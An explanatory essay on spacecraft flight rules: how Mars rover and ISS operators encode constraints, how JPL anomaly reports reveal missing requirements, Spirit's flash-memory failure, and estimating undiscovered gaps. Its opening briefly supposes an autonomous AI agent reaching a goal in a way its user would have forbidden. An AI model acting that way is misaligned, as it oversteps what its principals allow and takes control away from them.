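# Spacecraft flight rules as records of what operators want, and what they show about instructing autonomous AI agents

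## What flight rules are and how a spacecraft is commanded

A flight rule is a written limit on how operators may use a spacecraft, or a decision they have made in advance about what to do in a given situation. It usually includes the reason. The operators are the people or teams responsible for commanding the craft. One rule for NASA's Mars rovers forbids driving while the robotic arm is out. A rule for the International Space Station covers a docking that goes wrong. If the station is still controlling its own attitude 65 seconds after a space shuttle makes contact, the shuttle crew opens the latches and backs out.

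Many flight rules exist because someone found that a seemingly complete instruction omitted something important. A mission's rules are therefore a long record of what people want from a machine they cannot touch. People who direct autonomous AI agents have a related problem, since an agent may reach its goal in a way its user would have forbidden if asked. Whether flight rules help with that problem depends on what they contain and how a team commands a spacecraft.

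### From goals to commands

Operators can't steer a Mars rover in real time because of the communication delay, which Hayden and Tumer (2005) put at 20 minutes in *Preliminary Report on Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events*, a survey of practice at three NASA centres. Instead, a team on Earth writes a command sequence, a timed list of commands that the rover carries out by itself, and learns afterwards how it went.

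For the Perseverance rover, which landed in February 2021, *COCPIT*, by Deliz, Connell and colleagues, describes this cycle through the planning software the whole team shares. Strategic planners, who work furthest ahead, model activities the rover has never performed on Mars, look at timing, heating and energy, and identify any extra validation needed. A second group keeps a look-ahead plan for the next three to five sols (a sol is a Martian day), fitting the scientists' priorities to the available power, data volume and relay orbiter passes. At the end of a shift, that group hands one or more sols to the tactical team.

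The tactical team turns goals into commands. It starts with the rover's latest data, because anything unexpected there may change the plan, and picks science targets from the new images. It then completes an activity plan, specifying details such as which camera filter to use and where on board to store the data. Software checks the plan against energy and data limits and against constraints, which are the conditions an acceptable plan must satisfy. After these checks, the team generates the command sequences, checks them against the flight rules, bundles them and transmits them. Tech Briefs describes a rover process that separates tactical from strategic work so that the tactical team can finish in 18 hours or less.

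Much of the judgement happens in conversation. In *My first day roving on Mars*, a newcomer shadowing a planning shift recalls a scientist asking whether the rover could raise its arm and drive over a rock. The lead planner immediately refused because it was too risky. A colleague had already whispered to the newcomer that the arm bobs around when the rover drives over a big rock. Instead, the team had the rover drive up to the rock, stop and take more pictures.

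Hayden and Tumer describe how the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre that runs the Mars rovers, checks and approves command sequences. Teams reuse stored, validated sequences wherever they can. They must first run any unvalidated part on a testbed on the ground, and even one command that is not normally part of a standard sequence requires this test. For critical events, such as entering orbit, outside reviewers walk through the sequence and the test results. The operations manager then approves the sequence and any waivers, which permit departures from a rule in a particular case. After transmission, the team confirms that the commands arrived intact before the spacecraft runs them.

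Operators take this care because nobody can go and repair the spacecraft. *Command Errors*, part of the documentation for a planning tool, lists consequences ranging from a missed observation to the permanent loss of the mission. Software on board limits the damage by putting the spacecraft into a safe mode when it detects certain faults. But it can't protect against some errors, because the faulty commands can appear valid. These errors include wrong inputs to a manoeuvre, the accidental deletion of a sequence, and a sequence that fails to set a parameter added in a new software version.

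### Requirements, procedures and fault protection

Flight rules are one of several kinds of instruction used in operating a spacecraft. *Constraint and Flight Rule Management for Space Mission Operations*, by Barreiro, Chachere and colleagues, describes how they were used in human spaceflight around 2010. They documented the limits within which the flight control team had to operate, and recorded decisions made in advance so that controllers had less to discuss during a mission.

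Design requirements apply to the people who build a spacecraft. For example, the design standard of NASA's Goddard centre tells designers to use units of measurement consistently. Flight rules apply to the people who operate the spacecraft, and they often cover problems that the design did not solve. Keyser (1974), in *Apollo Experience Report*, a NASA account of mission rules in the Moon programme, explains that when planners could not satisfy a constraint by changing the mission design, they wrote a rule to protect it. Sometimes no rule was enough, and they had to change the mission profile or the way a spacecraft system operated.

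Procedures list steps to carry out. In an example from Hayden and Tumer, the exhaust from a docking shuttle's thrusters could damage or break one of the station's solar arrays. From the hazard report, the operations staff can derive a procedural step (turn the arrays away), a flight rule (verify that they are turned away) and a piece of crew training (check the arrays before coming within 400 feet). The rule states a condition that must hold, whatever steps were used to meet it.

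Automatic fault protection is software on the spacecraft that acts without waiting for operators. On Earth Observing-1, a Goddard satellite, one monitor watched the battery. Below 85 percent charge it issued a message, and between 30 and 70 percent it started commands that shed electrical loads and put the satellite into a safe state. Another monitor reacted when the satellite began to turn its open instruments towards the Sun. It did not allow for the Earth's shadow, where that manoeuvre is harmless, so operators disabled the monitor when they needed the manoeuvre and enabled it again afterwards. A badly chosen limit can also do harm. On the asteroid mission NEAR, the normal jolt of engine start-up exceeded a safety threshold that was too low for that spacecraft. The software aborted the burn, but a command was missing from the abort script, and the spacecraft tumbled while its thrusters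 fired thousands of times.

### Where the written rules began

In the United States, flight rules developed with the first crewed flights. Christopher Kraft, who led NASA's flight controllers, recalled of the earliest Mercury launches that "we didn't know enough rules". After nine crewed missions, according to Time's *Conductor in a Command Post*, the rule book had 300 pages and 882 entries. By Apollo, the rules were formal agreements among managers, crews, flight controllers and contractors about what to do when something went wrong. Controllers began drafting the specific rules about six months before launch. From about 90 days before launch, they and the crew tested them in simulations. They kept rewriting the rules until lift-off, often because a simulation had shown there was too little time or data to apply one. Keyser estimates that about 80 percent of all problems met in flight during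 Apollo already had a documented response. Controllers worked out the rest during the flight by the same reasoning, with little or no time to test the answer.

### How many rules, and what one looks like

The numbers have grown since. Barreiro and colleagues report that in a typical six-month period the space station team managed about 1,000 generic flight rules, which apply to every flight, and 100 flight-specific ones. Mission planners also had 300 planning ground rules and 100 crew scheduling constraints for laying out the crew's days. For robotic missions, JPL's *FRESH*, the documentation of a program that checks command sequences, gives a range of hundreds to thousands of rules per mission. The two counts are not directly comparable, because many JPL rules are a single prohibition, such as not sending one command within so many seconds of another, while a station rule can run to several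 pages. A mission's flight rules, its planning limits and the checks built into its software tools together make up its constraint library.

Barreiro and colleagues reproduce all of station rule B15-24, a short rule about the amateur radio sets that astronauts keep on board.

| Part | Content in B15-24 |
|---|---|
| Text | "Amateur radios shall be deactivated during ISS EVA's" (an EVA is a spacewalk) |
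| Hazard report | RSCE-0015-INT of 15 February 2005, on radio irradiation of the station's Russian segment; because of it the crew must switch off one set, Sputnik-SM |
| Interference | Up to 47.2 decibels on the voice link to Russian spacesuits, up to 1.4 on their telemetry link, up to 23.8 on the links of American suits |
| Flights covered | Flight ULF1.1 and all later ones |
| Coordination | A tag requires controllers to notify or coordinate with Russia when the rule applies or changes |
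| Matching crew activity | Five minutes for the crew to switch off two named radio sets beforehand |

The interference figures come from engineering analysis. Decibels are logarithmic, so 47.2 dB is a factor of about 50,000 in signal power, 23.8 dB is a factor of about 240, and 1.4 dB is a loss of less than a third. In the worst case, therefore, a spacewalker in a Russian suit could lose voice contact but still send telemetry.

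The recorded reason, or rationale, also shows that the rule has two separate grounds. The hazard report covers only the Sputnik-SM set, and the rule includes the other radio because it too can interfere with the suits. If engineers removed the Sputnik-SM set, the rule would still be needed for the other radio, but nobody could work that out from its one-line text.

The crew activity is in a separate planning document, which cites B15-24 as a source and schedules five minutes for a crew member to meet the rule's condition. The document goes further than the rule by requiring the crew to switch the radios off before Russian vehicle events as well as before spacewalks.

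Suppose a planner, human or software, receives the goal of a spacewalk and a good description of the suits, the airlock and the timetable. That material doesn't mention a hobby radio in another module. Before someone wrote the rule, switching the radio off was an unstated constraint, meaning a condition the operators would have insisted on if asked but that appeared in no instruction, rule or model the planner had.

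### Physical limits, workarounds and ways of working

JPL says its flight rules are typically of three kinds. Some cover problems that engineers found in development and did not fully fix before flight. Others cover oddities of the design that the project decided to accept. The rest cover "other known ways we do not wish to operate our spacecraft", including rules meant to keep operations efficient and the operators sane.

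Most of that list is about flaws, and it has no separate entry for plain physical limits, although every mission has them. The station's rule writers, for instance, take certification limits from a data book that the spacecraft's contractor supplies. It is more useful to sort rules by whether they come from a physical limit, a flaw or quirk that operators have to work around, or a decision about how operators want to work. The flight rules of the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which Hayden and Tumer summarise, include examples of each.

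The arm had to be stowed whenever the wheels or steering motors moved, because contact with the terrain could damage it. The engineers who built the arm knew about this physical limit, and a scientist asking for a drive had no reason to mention it. Such a rule passes specialists' knowledge on to everyone who plans, and a patient reader of the design documents could have worked it out without asking anyone.

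Barreiro and colleagues define workarounds as constraints that deal with a gap between a system's intended behaviour and its true behaviour. Common causes are software bugs, hardware anomalies and design defects. For example, the rover immediately executed any command that arrived after its scheduled time. Because the rover's clock drifted, operators had to correct for the drift whenever they uploaded a sequence. Another rule kept the cameras idle while the rover updated its estimate of its own orientation, because an update in the middle of a panorama made the pictures join up as if the rover had stood in two places. Such rules mostly record discoveries about the machine, so operators can't state them until somebody notices the gap, even under close questioning.

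After any drive, the team was not allowed to move the arm until it had verified that the arm had enough clearance, allowing for uncertainty about where the rover had stopped. The hardware would not have prevented the move, but the operators had decided that this judgement should stay with people on Earth. Nobody could have learned of that decision by inspecting the rover. Rules about ways of working come closest to recording what operators want, which can be learned only from the operators themselves or from what they do.

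Many rules combine these kinds. The rovers' batteries had to keep at least 40 percent of their charge before the thirtieth day on the surface and at least 20 percent after it, with an allowance for the uncertain effects of dust. These limits partly reflect physics, because a battery cell has a minimum voltage, but they also reflect how much risk the team would accept before and after that day.

### Constraints and preferences

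A constraint separates acceptable plans from unacceptable ones, while a preference ranks the acceptable ones. One station rule contains both. A shuttle crew needed a working hand-held laser rangefinder to fly around the station at close range. The explanatory text adds that a centreline camera, "although desirable, is not required". The rangefinder is a constraint and the camera is a preference, recorded only because someone mentioned it while explaining something else.

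Operators can also be wrong about which of the two they have. While preparing for Apollo 11, planners found that for some landing sites the ground would lose telemetry and tracking from the lunar module between 50,000 and 20,000 feet. The programme office declined to change the hardware or software, citing weight, schedule and cost. The crew thought voice contact was enough and did not want to commit to turning the spacecraft to suit its antennas. The flight controllers called continuous data mandatory and wrote that into their preliminary rules. Keyser relates that after everyone went through the simulations, the controllers required only enough data for each decision to continue the descent. The final rule, dated May 1969, called for an abort if telemetry was lost early in the powered descent, but allowed the landing to continue if it was lost in the last stretch before touchdown.

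## Where flight rules come from and how many come from incidents

The Apollo flight controllers gave up their demand for continuous telemetry because of what they saw in simulations before the mission flew. Other rules begin in documents written before any rehearsal. Barreiro and colleagues list the sources of the rules that NASA's human spaceflight teams use. One is the contractor's data book on the spacecraft. Another is hazard reports, which describe ways the crew or vehicle could come to harm, and operators write rules to reduce each danger. Engineers find further limits by analysing the systems. The remaining rules come from experience, which controllers and crews write down in technical meetings before a flight, during training and in sessions after the mission.

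Robotic missions also get rules from testing. Before Europa Clipper left for Jupiter in October 2024, its team wrote the constraints it had learned in testing into the documents that control operations (Cangahuala, Johnson and colleagues, *Europa Clipper*, 2026). Some test findings are known defects that a team has not fixed in time. A NASA software handbook advises teams to include operations notes on how to mitigate each one.

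A single rule can have several sources, as the space station's amateur radio rule does, so anyone counting rules by origin would have to decide how to classify such rules.

Data books and hazard reports record what engineers already knew. Tests, training and flight can reveal conditions that nobody had thought to write down, and JPL has a form for recording these discoveries.

### Reports of surprise

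JPL's operators fill in an Incident/Surprise/Anomaly (ISA) report when a spacecraft in flight behaves unexpectedly. The operator describes the event when it happens, an analyst then investigates and adds an explanation, and the last part describes the corrective action. The report stays open until all three parts are complete and signed, so a closed ISA records the event, its cause and whatever the team changed as a result. Test teams on the ground use a similar form.

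An operator's surprise is enough to justify an ISA, whereas a defect report needs a standard that the machine failed to meet, usually a written requirement. A machine can do harm in ways the requirements don't cover. People also expect a great deal that they have never written down, so a surprise may be the first sign of an unstated constraint. On one spacecraft, a problem occurred when two streams of data went out at the same time, and the team recognised that it needed a requirement against this only when it investigated.

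A report is still useful when the software was right and the operator was wrong, because the next operator may make the same mistake.

Operators also use ISAs to record near misses, in which fault protection or luck prevented a failure. In six of the cases JPL researchers examined, an anomaly had triggered a safe mode or another protective response. The spacecraft had handled the anomaly, but the analysis still led to a new software requirement to prevent a repeat.

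However, a dangerous situation leads to a report only if it occurs and someone notices it. A constraint that every operator respects out of habit may therefore never appear in the anomaly record.

### What 189 critical reports led to

Robyn Lutz and Inés Carmen Mikulski, two engineers at JPL, analysed these reports in a series of papers in the early 2000s. *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution* covers 189 ISAs of the highest criticality from seven spacecraft launched between 1989 and 1999: Galileo, Mars Global Surveyor, Cassini, Deep Space 1, Mars Climate Orbiter, Mars Polar Lander and Stardust. A report counted as critical if, for example, the project had judged that the risk was unacceptable and had no workaround.

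The two engineers adapted a method from IBM called Orthogonal Defect Classification. They labelled each report with the activity under way, the condition that triggered the anomaly, what the team fixed and the kind of fix. Each engineer classified every report separately, and they then discussed and settled any disagreements.

Of the 189 reports, 44 led to a change in the flight software, the programs that run on the spacecraft. Fifteen of these changes affected only the code and nine affected the design logic. Another nine were a mixed group, including faulty earlier patches and cases with too little information to classify. The remaining eleven introduced new requirements.

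Seven of the eleven dealt with rare events. In one, debris unexpectedly flowed out and interfered with the spacecraft's ability to work out its position. In another, software asked for data just as the data became unavailable, and several components lost synchronisation. Three scenarios caused overflows, one after both units of a redundant pair had failed. The other two involved an unusual path through the code and an unforeseen use of obsolete data.

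The other four made software compensate for hardware problems. In one, a solar panel had not deployed as planned. In another, firing a thruster caused an unexpected rotation. In the third, an antenna caused false readings in nearby sensors, which made the spacecraft reset components needlessly. In the fourth, fault protection had switched off a failing component, and engineers then realised that its two backups might one day fail in a worse way. The software would then need to switch the first one back on, because it would be the least broken of the three.

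None of the eleven corrected a requirement that had been wrong. This surprised Lutz and Mikulski, who suggested that testing had been effective at removing mistaken requirements before launch. The remaining gaps involved subtle or unlikely circumstances, and they found it hard to see how better requirements work during development could have prevented these gaps. This is discouraging for anyone trying to learn what operators want, because an interviewer who asked the operators for every condition they cared about before the debris appeared would probably not have heard about it.

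Prokop's later study, *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, also found many omissions in a different sample, 55 software incidents from 1962 to 2023, nine-tenths of them in aerospace. In 40 percent of the incidents, the software lacked code that someone could have added, including code for requirements that nobody had written. When a group of F-22 fighters first deployed abroad in 2007, their computer systems crashed as they crossed the International Date Line. Prokop asks whether somebody should have written a requirement about crossing that line, or whether a realistic test would have been a better way to find the problem. Prokop attributes 16 percent of the incidents to "unknown-unknowns", which a team could not have discovered beforehand with reasonable effort. These are judgements made in hindsight about well-known failures, so the percentages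 do not describe ordinary operations.

### Four ways to close a report

A new requirement does not have to go into software. *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations* (Lutz and Mikulski) extends the analysis to reports that ended in other ways, and to misunderstandings as well as omissions. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) then completes the comparison with 463 reports from testing the Mars Exploration Rovers, Spirit and Opportunity. Lutz and Mikulski found the same four outcomes in ground testing and in flight.

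| Outcome | What the team had discovered | Rover tests (463 reports) | Flight (189 critical reports) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the software | A missing requirement | 46 | 11 |
| Change a procedure | A missing requirement | 3 | 7 |
| Change the documentation | A misunderstanding of correct behaviour | 5 | 3 |
| Change nothing | A misunderstanding of correct behaviour | 26 | 4 |
| All four | | 80 | 25 |

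The 46 missing requirements in the top row came from 218 test reports that led to flight software changes. Many involved timing or start-up, where one part depended on another in a way nobody had specified. For instance, one component had to wait for a motor to finish its initial move. Testing mostly exposed dependencies like this, while flight exposed rare events and failing hardware.

When a team changes a procedure, it leaves the software as it is and has the spacecraft avoid the situation that caused the problem. On one mission, operators loaded new software into an area of memory that was still active, and the spacecraft performed an aerobraking manoeuvre twice instead of once. The team added a procedure to prevent this from happening again. In another of the seven flight cases, the team added a procedure for recovering the commands still waiting to run after an abnormal termination.

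Documentation changes deal with correct behaviour that surprised someone. In the rover tests, people wrongly assumed that certain heaters would stay off while the software moved between two modes, so the team corrected the design document. In flight, an operator misunderstood what a command would set off, which led to a drop in battery power, so the project documented the command and its behaviour in a flight rule. Lutz and Mikulski describe only this one of the 25 flight cases as ending in a flight rule, although some of the new procedures may have served the same purpose.

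The last outcome is to change nothing. Test teams closed 64 of the rover reports without a fix, usually for good reason, such as when a newer version of the software had removed the issue. In 26 of them, however, Lutz and Mikulski thought that operators could later be confused in the same way. One tester sent commands to a unit that was switched off and expected it to reject them, but they ran when the unit restarted. The specification required this, but an operator who did not know that could cause serious trouble.

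People repeatedly mistook a channel that held the highest value so far for one that held the current value, mixed up relative and absolute times, and took a component that was not responding for one that was unavailable. On one instrument, "deploy" meant closing the cover and "stow" meant opening it. A planner that relied on the ordinary English meanings of these words would probably confuse the two commands too.

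### Why operators should not lean on procedures

Changing the flight software of a distant spacecraft is expensive and can introduce new faults, so operators have good reason to prefer a new procedure. Sometimes a procedure is the only practical remedy. On Cassini, a helium regulator leaked, probably because debris kept a valve in it from closing fully. Spaceflight Now reported that engineers dealt with the leak by waiting until about 70 seconds before main engine ignition to open another valve downstream.

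Lutz and Mikulski nevertheless advise teams to put newly discovered requirements into software where they can. A procedure works only if people know about it, recognise when it applies and carry it out correctly every time. They call it "overly optimistic" to ask users to avoid a scenario when a mistake would have severe consequences. They worry more about a seven-year journey to Saturn followed by years of science than about a Mars mission lasting months, because over a long mission people leave and take their knowledge with them.

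In *Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations*, Lutz and Mikulski draw their evidence from a slightly larger set of 199 critical reports, collected from the same seven spacecraft up to August 2001. In 58 of these, the remedy concerned a procedure. For 41, the team wrote a new procedure or updated an old one. In the other 17, a suitable procedure already existed but nobody had used it, usually because it had not reached the people who needed it. Flight rules can fail in the same way, as in one anomaly the paper mentions, where the operators did not apply a relevant rule that was available.

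The NASA Engineering and Safety Center's *Recurring Causes of Human Spaceflight Mishaps during Flight Tests and Early Operations* examined eight mishaps and listed incomplete procedures among the nine most frequent issues.

A team can also use a procedure as a stopgap. After Europa Clipper's launch, engineers found that its software mishandled an error flag from the unit that senses the craft's rotation, so it could accept bad data as good. In the worst case, the spacecraft could have drifted from its planned orientation and overheated or chilled its hardware. Cangahuala and colleagues report that the team adjusted a timing parameter that governs the response to losing the Sun, and wrote sequences that forced the spacecraft back to its normal orientation after certain activities. A software update later corrected the fault.

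### Do rules accumulate from incidents?

The JPL studies only partly support the idea that flight rules come from past accidents, with one prohibition for each. Lutz and Mikulski counted anomalies, and an anomaly can produce several rules or none. Of the 189 critical flight reports, 164 revealed neither a missing requirement nor a misunderstanding of the kinds they were looking for. In the set of 199, teams fixed nothing in 27 cases, including five on spacecraft that had been lost and eight false alarms in which the software had behaved correctly.

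Seven of the 189 critical reports led to a procedure that met a newly discovered requirement, and one more led to a flight rule. If we count procedures created or updated for any reason, the figure is 41 of the 199 reports, or about six for each of the seven spacecraft. JPL missions typically have hundreds or thousands of flight rules, so critical incidents in flight would account for only a small part of them even if every one of those procedures had become a rule.

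Operators also rarely used procedures to compensate for faults in the flight software. Lutz and Mikulski checked the 145 critical reports that had not led to a flight software change and found only six in which a flight software problem had been handled in some other way. Four of these involved procedures.

These figures leave out less serious anomalies, which are probably far more common and may generate most rules. On Europa Clipper, a large fraction of the first year's anomalies were minor, such as newly understood quirks of the spacecraft or the ground software, and the team resolved them by changing settings, procedures or flight rules. The 189 reports also exclude everything each mission's team learned from testing and training before launch. If "incident" includes a surprise in a test laboratory, the share of rules that come from incidents must be larger, but these data don't show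 by how much.

Only 36 of the 199 anomalies in the critical reports (18 percent) occurred during launch, arrival in orbit, landing or another critical phase. But these phases take up little of a mission that lasts years, so they may well have had more anomalies per day than quiet periods did.

No published study seems to count flight rules by origin, which would settle how many come from incidents. Later researchers continued to count faults. Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi (2010), in *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software*, sorted software faults by behavior, separating those that testers can isolate easily from those that seem to appear at random. Alonso, Grottke and colleagues (2013), in *An empirical investigation of fault repairs and mitigations in space mission system*, classified how JPL and NASA missions had repaired or mitigated such faults. Their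 classification is closer to the question, but it still starts from faults, so it leaves out every rule that began as a data-book limit or a decision about how to work.

Europa Clipper's team has published an inventory of its own rules, which it sorts by how much a violation would matter:

| Category | Meaning | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A: flight rule or constraint | A violation may damage hardware, put the spacecraft into safe mode or cost the mission a main science objective | 252 |
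| B: flight rule or constraint | A violation may lose or delay data, though the mission would still meet its overall objectives | 170 |
| C: guideline | Best practice or a method that the team has already tested | 237 |
| I: idiosyncrasy | Expected behaviour that people might not find intuitive | 303 |

Idiosyncrasies make up nearly a third of the 962 entries. Many of them seem to have been written down after the spacecraft behaved correctly but not as someone expected. Engineers could also have listed some of them directly from the design, so the category is only weak evidence of where the entries came from.

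On present evidence, most flight rules probably come from design knowledge, analysis, testing and rehearsal, and fewer come from incidents in flight. The rules that come from incidents matter more than their number suggests, because some cover conditions that careful people failed to foresee despite years of preparation. Operators also drop or relax rules. As Cassini approached its planned destruction, its team told NASA that it had relaxed many of the limits it used to place on scientists, such as how fast they could turn the spacecraft.

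### Estimating the gaps nobody has found

A team that keeps finding gaps will want to know how many more surprises to expect. Lutz and Mikulski mention statistical models that estimate the defects remaining in software, but they aimed only to describe anomalies. With the Good-Turing estimate, a simple method from another field, a team can learn about the gaps it has not found from its record of anomalies. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Ecologists use it to estimate how likely it is that the next animal they catch will belong to a species they have not yet seen.

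Suppose a team has *N* anomaly reports, each of which exposed one gap in its written constraints. If *N*₁ of those gaps appear in only one report, the chance that the next report will expose a gap nobody has seen before is roughly *N*₁/*N*.

If a gap has probability *p* of turning up in any one report, the probability that it turns up exactly once in *N* reports is *Np*(1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1). Adding this up over all gaps gives the expected value of *N*₁, and dividing by *N* leaves the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1). Each term is the probability that a gap stays hidden through *N* − 1 reports and then appears in the *N*th, so the sum is the chance that the *N*th report exposes something new. With more than a handful of reports, the chance for report *N* + 1 is almost the same.

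Suppose a team has 40 reports. Twenty-five each exposed a gap seen only once, and the other 15 exposed five gaps seen three times each. The team knows of 30 gaps, and the chance that the next report of this kind exposes a new one is about 25/40, or 62.5 percent. With so few reports, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points. If only four of the 40 reports had exposed gaps seen once, the estimate would be 10 percent, and the team could reasonably believe it had found most of the gaps that its current way of working would reveal.

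Most real reports expose no gap. If the team's 40 reports came from a set of 300, and the other 260 exposed no gaps, the chance that the next report of any kind exposes a new gap would be 25/300, or about 8 percent. Neither figure estimates how many gaps remain or how dangerous they are. One unseen gap could destroy the spacecraft, even if a hundred others might each mean losing only one photograph.

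The method assumes that every report is an independent draw from a fixed distribution. Operators break this assumption when they write a rule or patch the software, because the gap they fixed should not turn up again. If a team fixed every gap as soon as it was reported, each gap would be reported only once, and the estimate would stay at 100 percent even if only one gap remained. The calculation works better on a batch of tests that a team runs before it fixes anything.

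A team can also track the rate of discovery directly. By mid-December 2002, about half a year before the Mars Exploration Rovers' launch, Lutz and Mikulski had found missing requirements in 35 of 160 test reports that led to flight software changes, or 22 percent. In the fuller set, they found them in 46 of 218, so the later 58 reports added about 11, or 19 percent. The subtraction is approximate because the two engineers seem to have reclassified some reports in between. Still, there is little sign that the testers were running out of missing requirements to find.

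New activities also change the distribution. NASA's *Europa Clipper Uses New Software Assurance Process* (2015) summarises an analysis of errors in the command files that operators send to spacecraft. The best predictors of errors were the number of files sent in a period and how novel the operations were. A team that has spent a year in cruise, repeating the same maintenance, may see very few new gaps and get a low estimate, which would be of little use for its first close flyby of a moon.

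Ageing hardware breaks the assumption even if operators never try anything new. Cassini, launched in 1997, used reaction wheels, which turn a spacecraft by changing their own spin. One of its engineers told NASA that the wheels became troublesome in 2010 and 2011, after which the team learned to use them more gently. A constraint on worn wheels could hardly have shown up in the reports from 1998, because the wheels were not yet worn. In the formula, that constraint's *p* was close to zero for a decade and then rose, so counting earlier surprises could not have warned the team. According to *Mission Summary of Cassini Spacecraft Guidance and Control Hardware Health and Performance*, the prime wheels had passed 130 percent of their revolution limit by the end of the mission in 2017.

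Four of the eleven new requirements in the JPL study came from failing or misbehaving hardware, so hardware problems are a regular source of gaps in the requirements on long missions. To anticipate these gaps, engineers have to consider how each part might fail and what would follow. Lutz and Mikulski recommend analysing hazards and failure scenarios during development and keeping the studies even when nobody acts on them, so that a later team can find the reasoning when a part breaks.

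## Incidents on Mars missions and the rules that followed

Engineers had rules for the Mars Exploration Rovers by June 2001, about two and a half years before Spirit and Opportunity landed in January 2004. Hayden and Tumer reproduce slides from a software review that month, which cover twenty kinds of activity, such as driving, moving the arm and sending data to an orbiter. For each pair, the slides specify what the rover's software should do when a command requests one activity while the other is running. The software can run both at once, make the new request wait, reject it, or stop the current activity to make way for the new one. It can also bar whatever it stopped or rejected from running later.

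Most clashes are listed with a short reason. If a command needs one of the arm's two spectrometers while the other is busy, the entry is "payload conflict - queue", apparently because both use the same interface, which is a physical limit. "Motor conflict" also seems to describe a physical limit, but the slides resolve it in different ways. Communicating with Earth through the main antenna takes priority over driving, whichever starts first. If driving conflicts with using Mini-TES, an infrared spectrometer, the activity that started first continues. The hardware makes these activities incompatible, but somebody had to decide which should take priority.

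If a second drive command arrives during a drive, the entry is "danger - kill current, reject new & prevent". The rover could have finished the first drive, so stopping it is a choice about how to operate, presumably made because overlapping drive commands suggest a mistake in the plan.

Hayden and Tumer also summarise the rovers' much longer list of flight rules, often in wording like this:

| Wording | Reason | Kind of rule |
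|---|---|---|
| "The MI dust cover shall be open only during MI imaging" | Dust on the optics degrades the microscopic imager (MI) | Physical limit |
| "During science operations, no movement of rover" | Motion blurs images and vibration degrades spectra | Physical limit |
| "Clock drift must be accurately accounted for when uploading sequence commands" | The rover immediately runs any command whose time has passed | Workaround |
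| "if a drive command is detected, ensure warmup heaters are turned on" | Cold wheel motors turn more slowly, but without damage | Way of working |
| "The ground should be in the loop for any time recovery scenarios" | If the clock loses power, the date resets to 1 January 2007 and all sequences stop | Way of working |

Mini-TES needs warming up because cold can damage it, while warming up the wheels only avoids a slow drive. Both requirements appear under the same heading, and a planner who saw only the instruction to heat could not tell which mattered more.

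Another rule required operators to verify "sufficient on-board data storage" before they sent new commands. Within three weeks of landing, Spirit ran out of RAM rather than data storage.

### Spirit's memory failure

On 21 January 2004, its eighteenth sol on Mars, the Spirit rover was scheduled to test the motor that moves a mirror in its Mini-TES instrument during a morning communication session with Earth, and then to brush a rock. Eleven minutes into the session, telemetry showed errors in the incoming commands, and the signal stopped soon afterwards. The operators first blamed bad weather at the ground station in Australia.

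Reeves and Neilson, in *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*, trace the failure to a commercial software library that managed the rover's files. Spirit stored its data in 224 megabytes of flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. The library kept an index of the files, including deleted ones, in the computer's working memory, so deleting a file freed flash memory but no working memory. Each directory's index stayed at the size needed for the most files the directory had ever held, and Spirit had been creating files since launch.

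The library started with 256 kilobytes for the index. When it needed more, two wrong settings let it take unlimited additional 256-kilobyte blocks from a pool it shared with the rest of the software. The pool normally had more than 4 megabytes free, enough for about sixteen blocks. On sol 18, many new files recording motor movements used up the remaining memory.

The library should then have failed to write the file and carried on. Instead, a third wrong setting froze the program that was writing the file. A health monitor detected the frozen program and restarted the computer, as its designers intended. But at each restart the library rebuilt the same oversized index from flash memory, and the next attempt to create a file froze the program again. The frozen program also held a lock that the shutdown process needed, so Spirit stayed awake at night and drained its batteries.

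On sol 21 the operators regained control with a command that told the software to ignore the flash memory. Engineers had included this command, an idea from the earlier Mars Pathfinder mission, in case of unforeseen trouble. Reeves and Neilson think Spirit might well have been lost without it. The team erased and reformatted the flash memory on sol 32 and resumed normal science the next day, having lost about two weeks of science to the failure.

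The software developers had assumed that total capacity was the only limit on storing files. They also believed that the number of files could not exceed 8,192, the maximum number of data products the rover could hold. Some knew that the library could take extra memory and planned to measure how much before choosing the final settings, but the compressed schedule left no time. Data from one rehearsal showed free memory falling, but nobody analysed them until after the failure.

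A JPL design guideline prohibited programs from taking memory from the shared pool after start-up, the behaviour that disabled Spirit. Engineers enforced the guideline for the software they wrote themselves but not for the commercial library.

After the failure, the project adopted new operating rules for both rovers:

- If free memory falls to 800 kilobytes or less, end all science and engineering activities.
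- Delete data from the rover within 24 hours of receiving them on Earth, where the team had previously taken 48.
- Remove directories that no longer contain any data files, which forces the library to release their part of the index.
- Give permanent priority to the telemetry that reports free memory.

At 800 kilobytes, the library could take only three more blocks before the pool ran out. The drawback of the new rules, according to Reeves and Neilson, was "a more conservative approach to gathering science data", which they did not quantify. In April 2004 the team loaded new software that cleared deleted files out of the directories, which made the rule about removing directories unnecessary.

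The new software did not put a fixed limit on the library's memory, which would have been the most direct remedy. The team worried that a limit might expose behaviour nobody had explored. The rovers had a limited life, and proper testing would have delayed the whole update, which also improved driving and data collection.

Almost everything the team learned from the failure itself was about the machine. Everyone already wanted Spirit to keep enough memory to run, and the guideline effectively required it, but the team had not known how the library treated deleted files. The choice of remedy shows more about what the operators would accept. They preferred losing some science and keeping a flaw they understood to making a correction they had not fully tested.

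### Opportunity and the Purgatory ripple

On 26 April 2005, Opportunity's wheels dug more than 10 centimetres into a ripple of soft sand during a drive across the Meridiani plain. According to JPL's *Looking Back at 'Purgatory Dune'* (2005), the team needed more than five weeks of planning, testing and careful driving to get the rover out.

The rovers normally estimated how far they had driven by counting wheel turns and measuring changes in their orientation. Engineers had designed for an error of no more than 10 percent over 100 metres, and this method was good enough on easy ground. But in loose sand, a wheel can turn without moving the rover forward, and the software still counts the turn as distance driven.

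Both rovers could already detect this with visual odometry. The rover photographs the ground before and after a short move, matches features between the two sets of images and calculates how far it has actually travelled. Maimone, Cheng and Matthies explain in *Two Years of Visual Odometry on the Mars Exploration Rovers* that it began as an "extra credit" capability, which the team had not included in its operations rehearsals. Even after it had worked well on Mars, operators used it selectively, especially on steep slopes. The rover's 20-megahertz computer took up to three minutes per step, which cut the effective driving speed by a factor of about ten.

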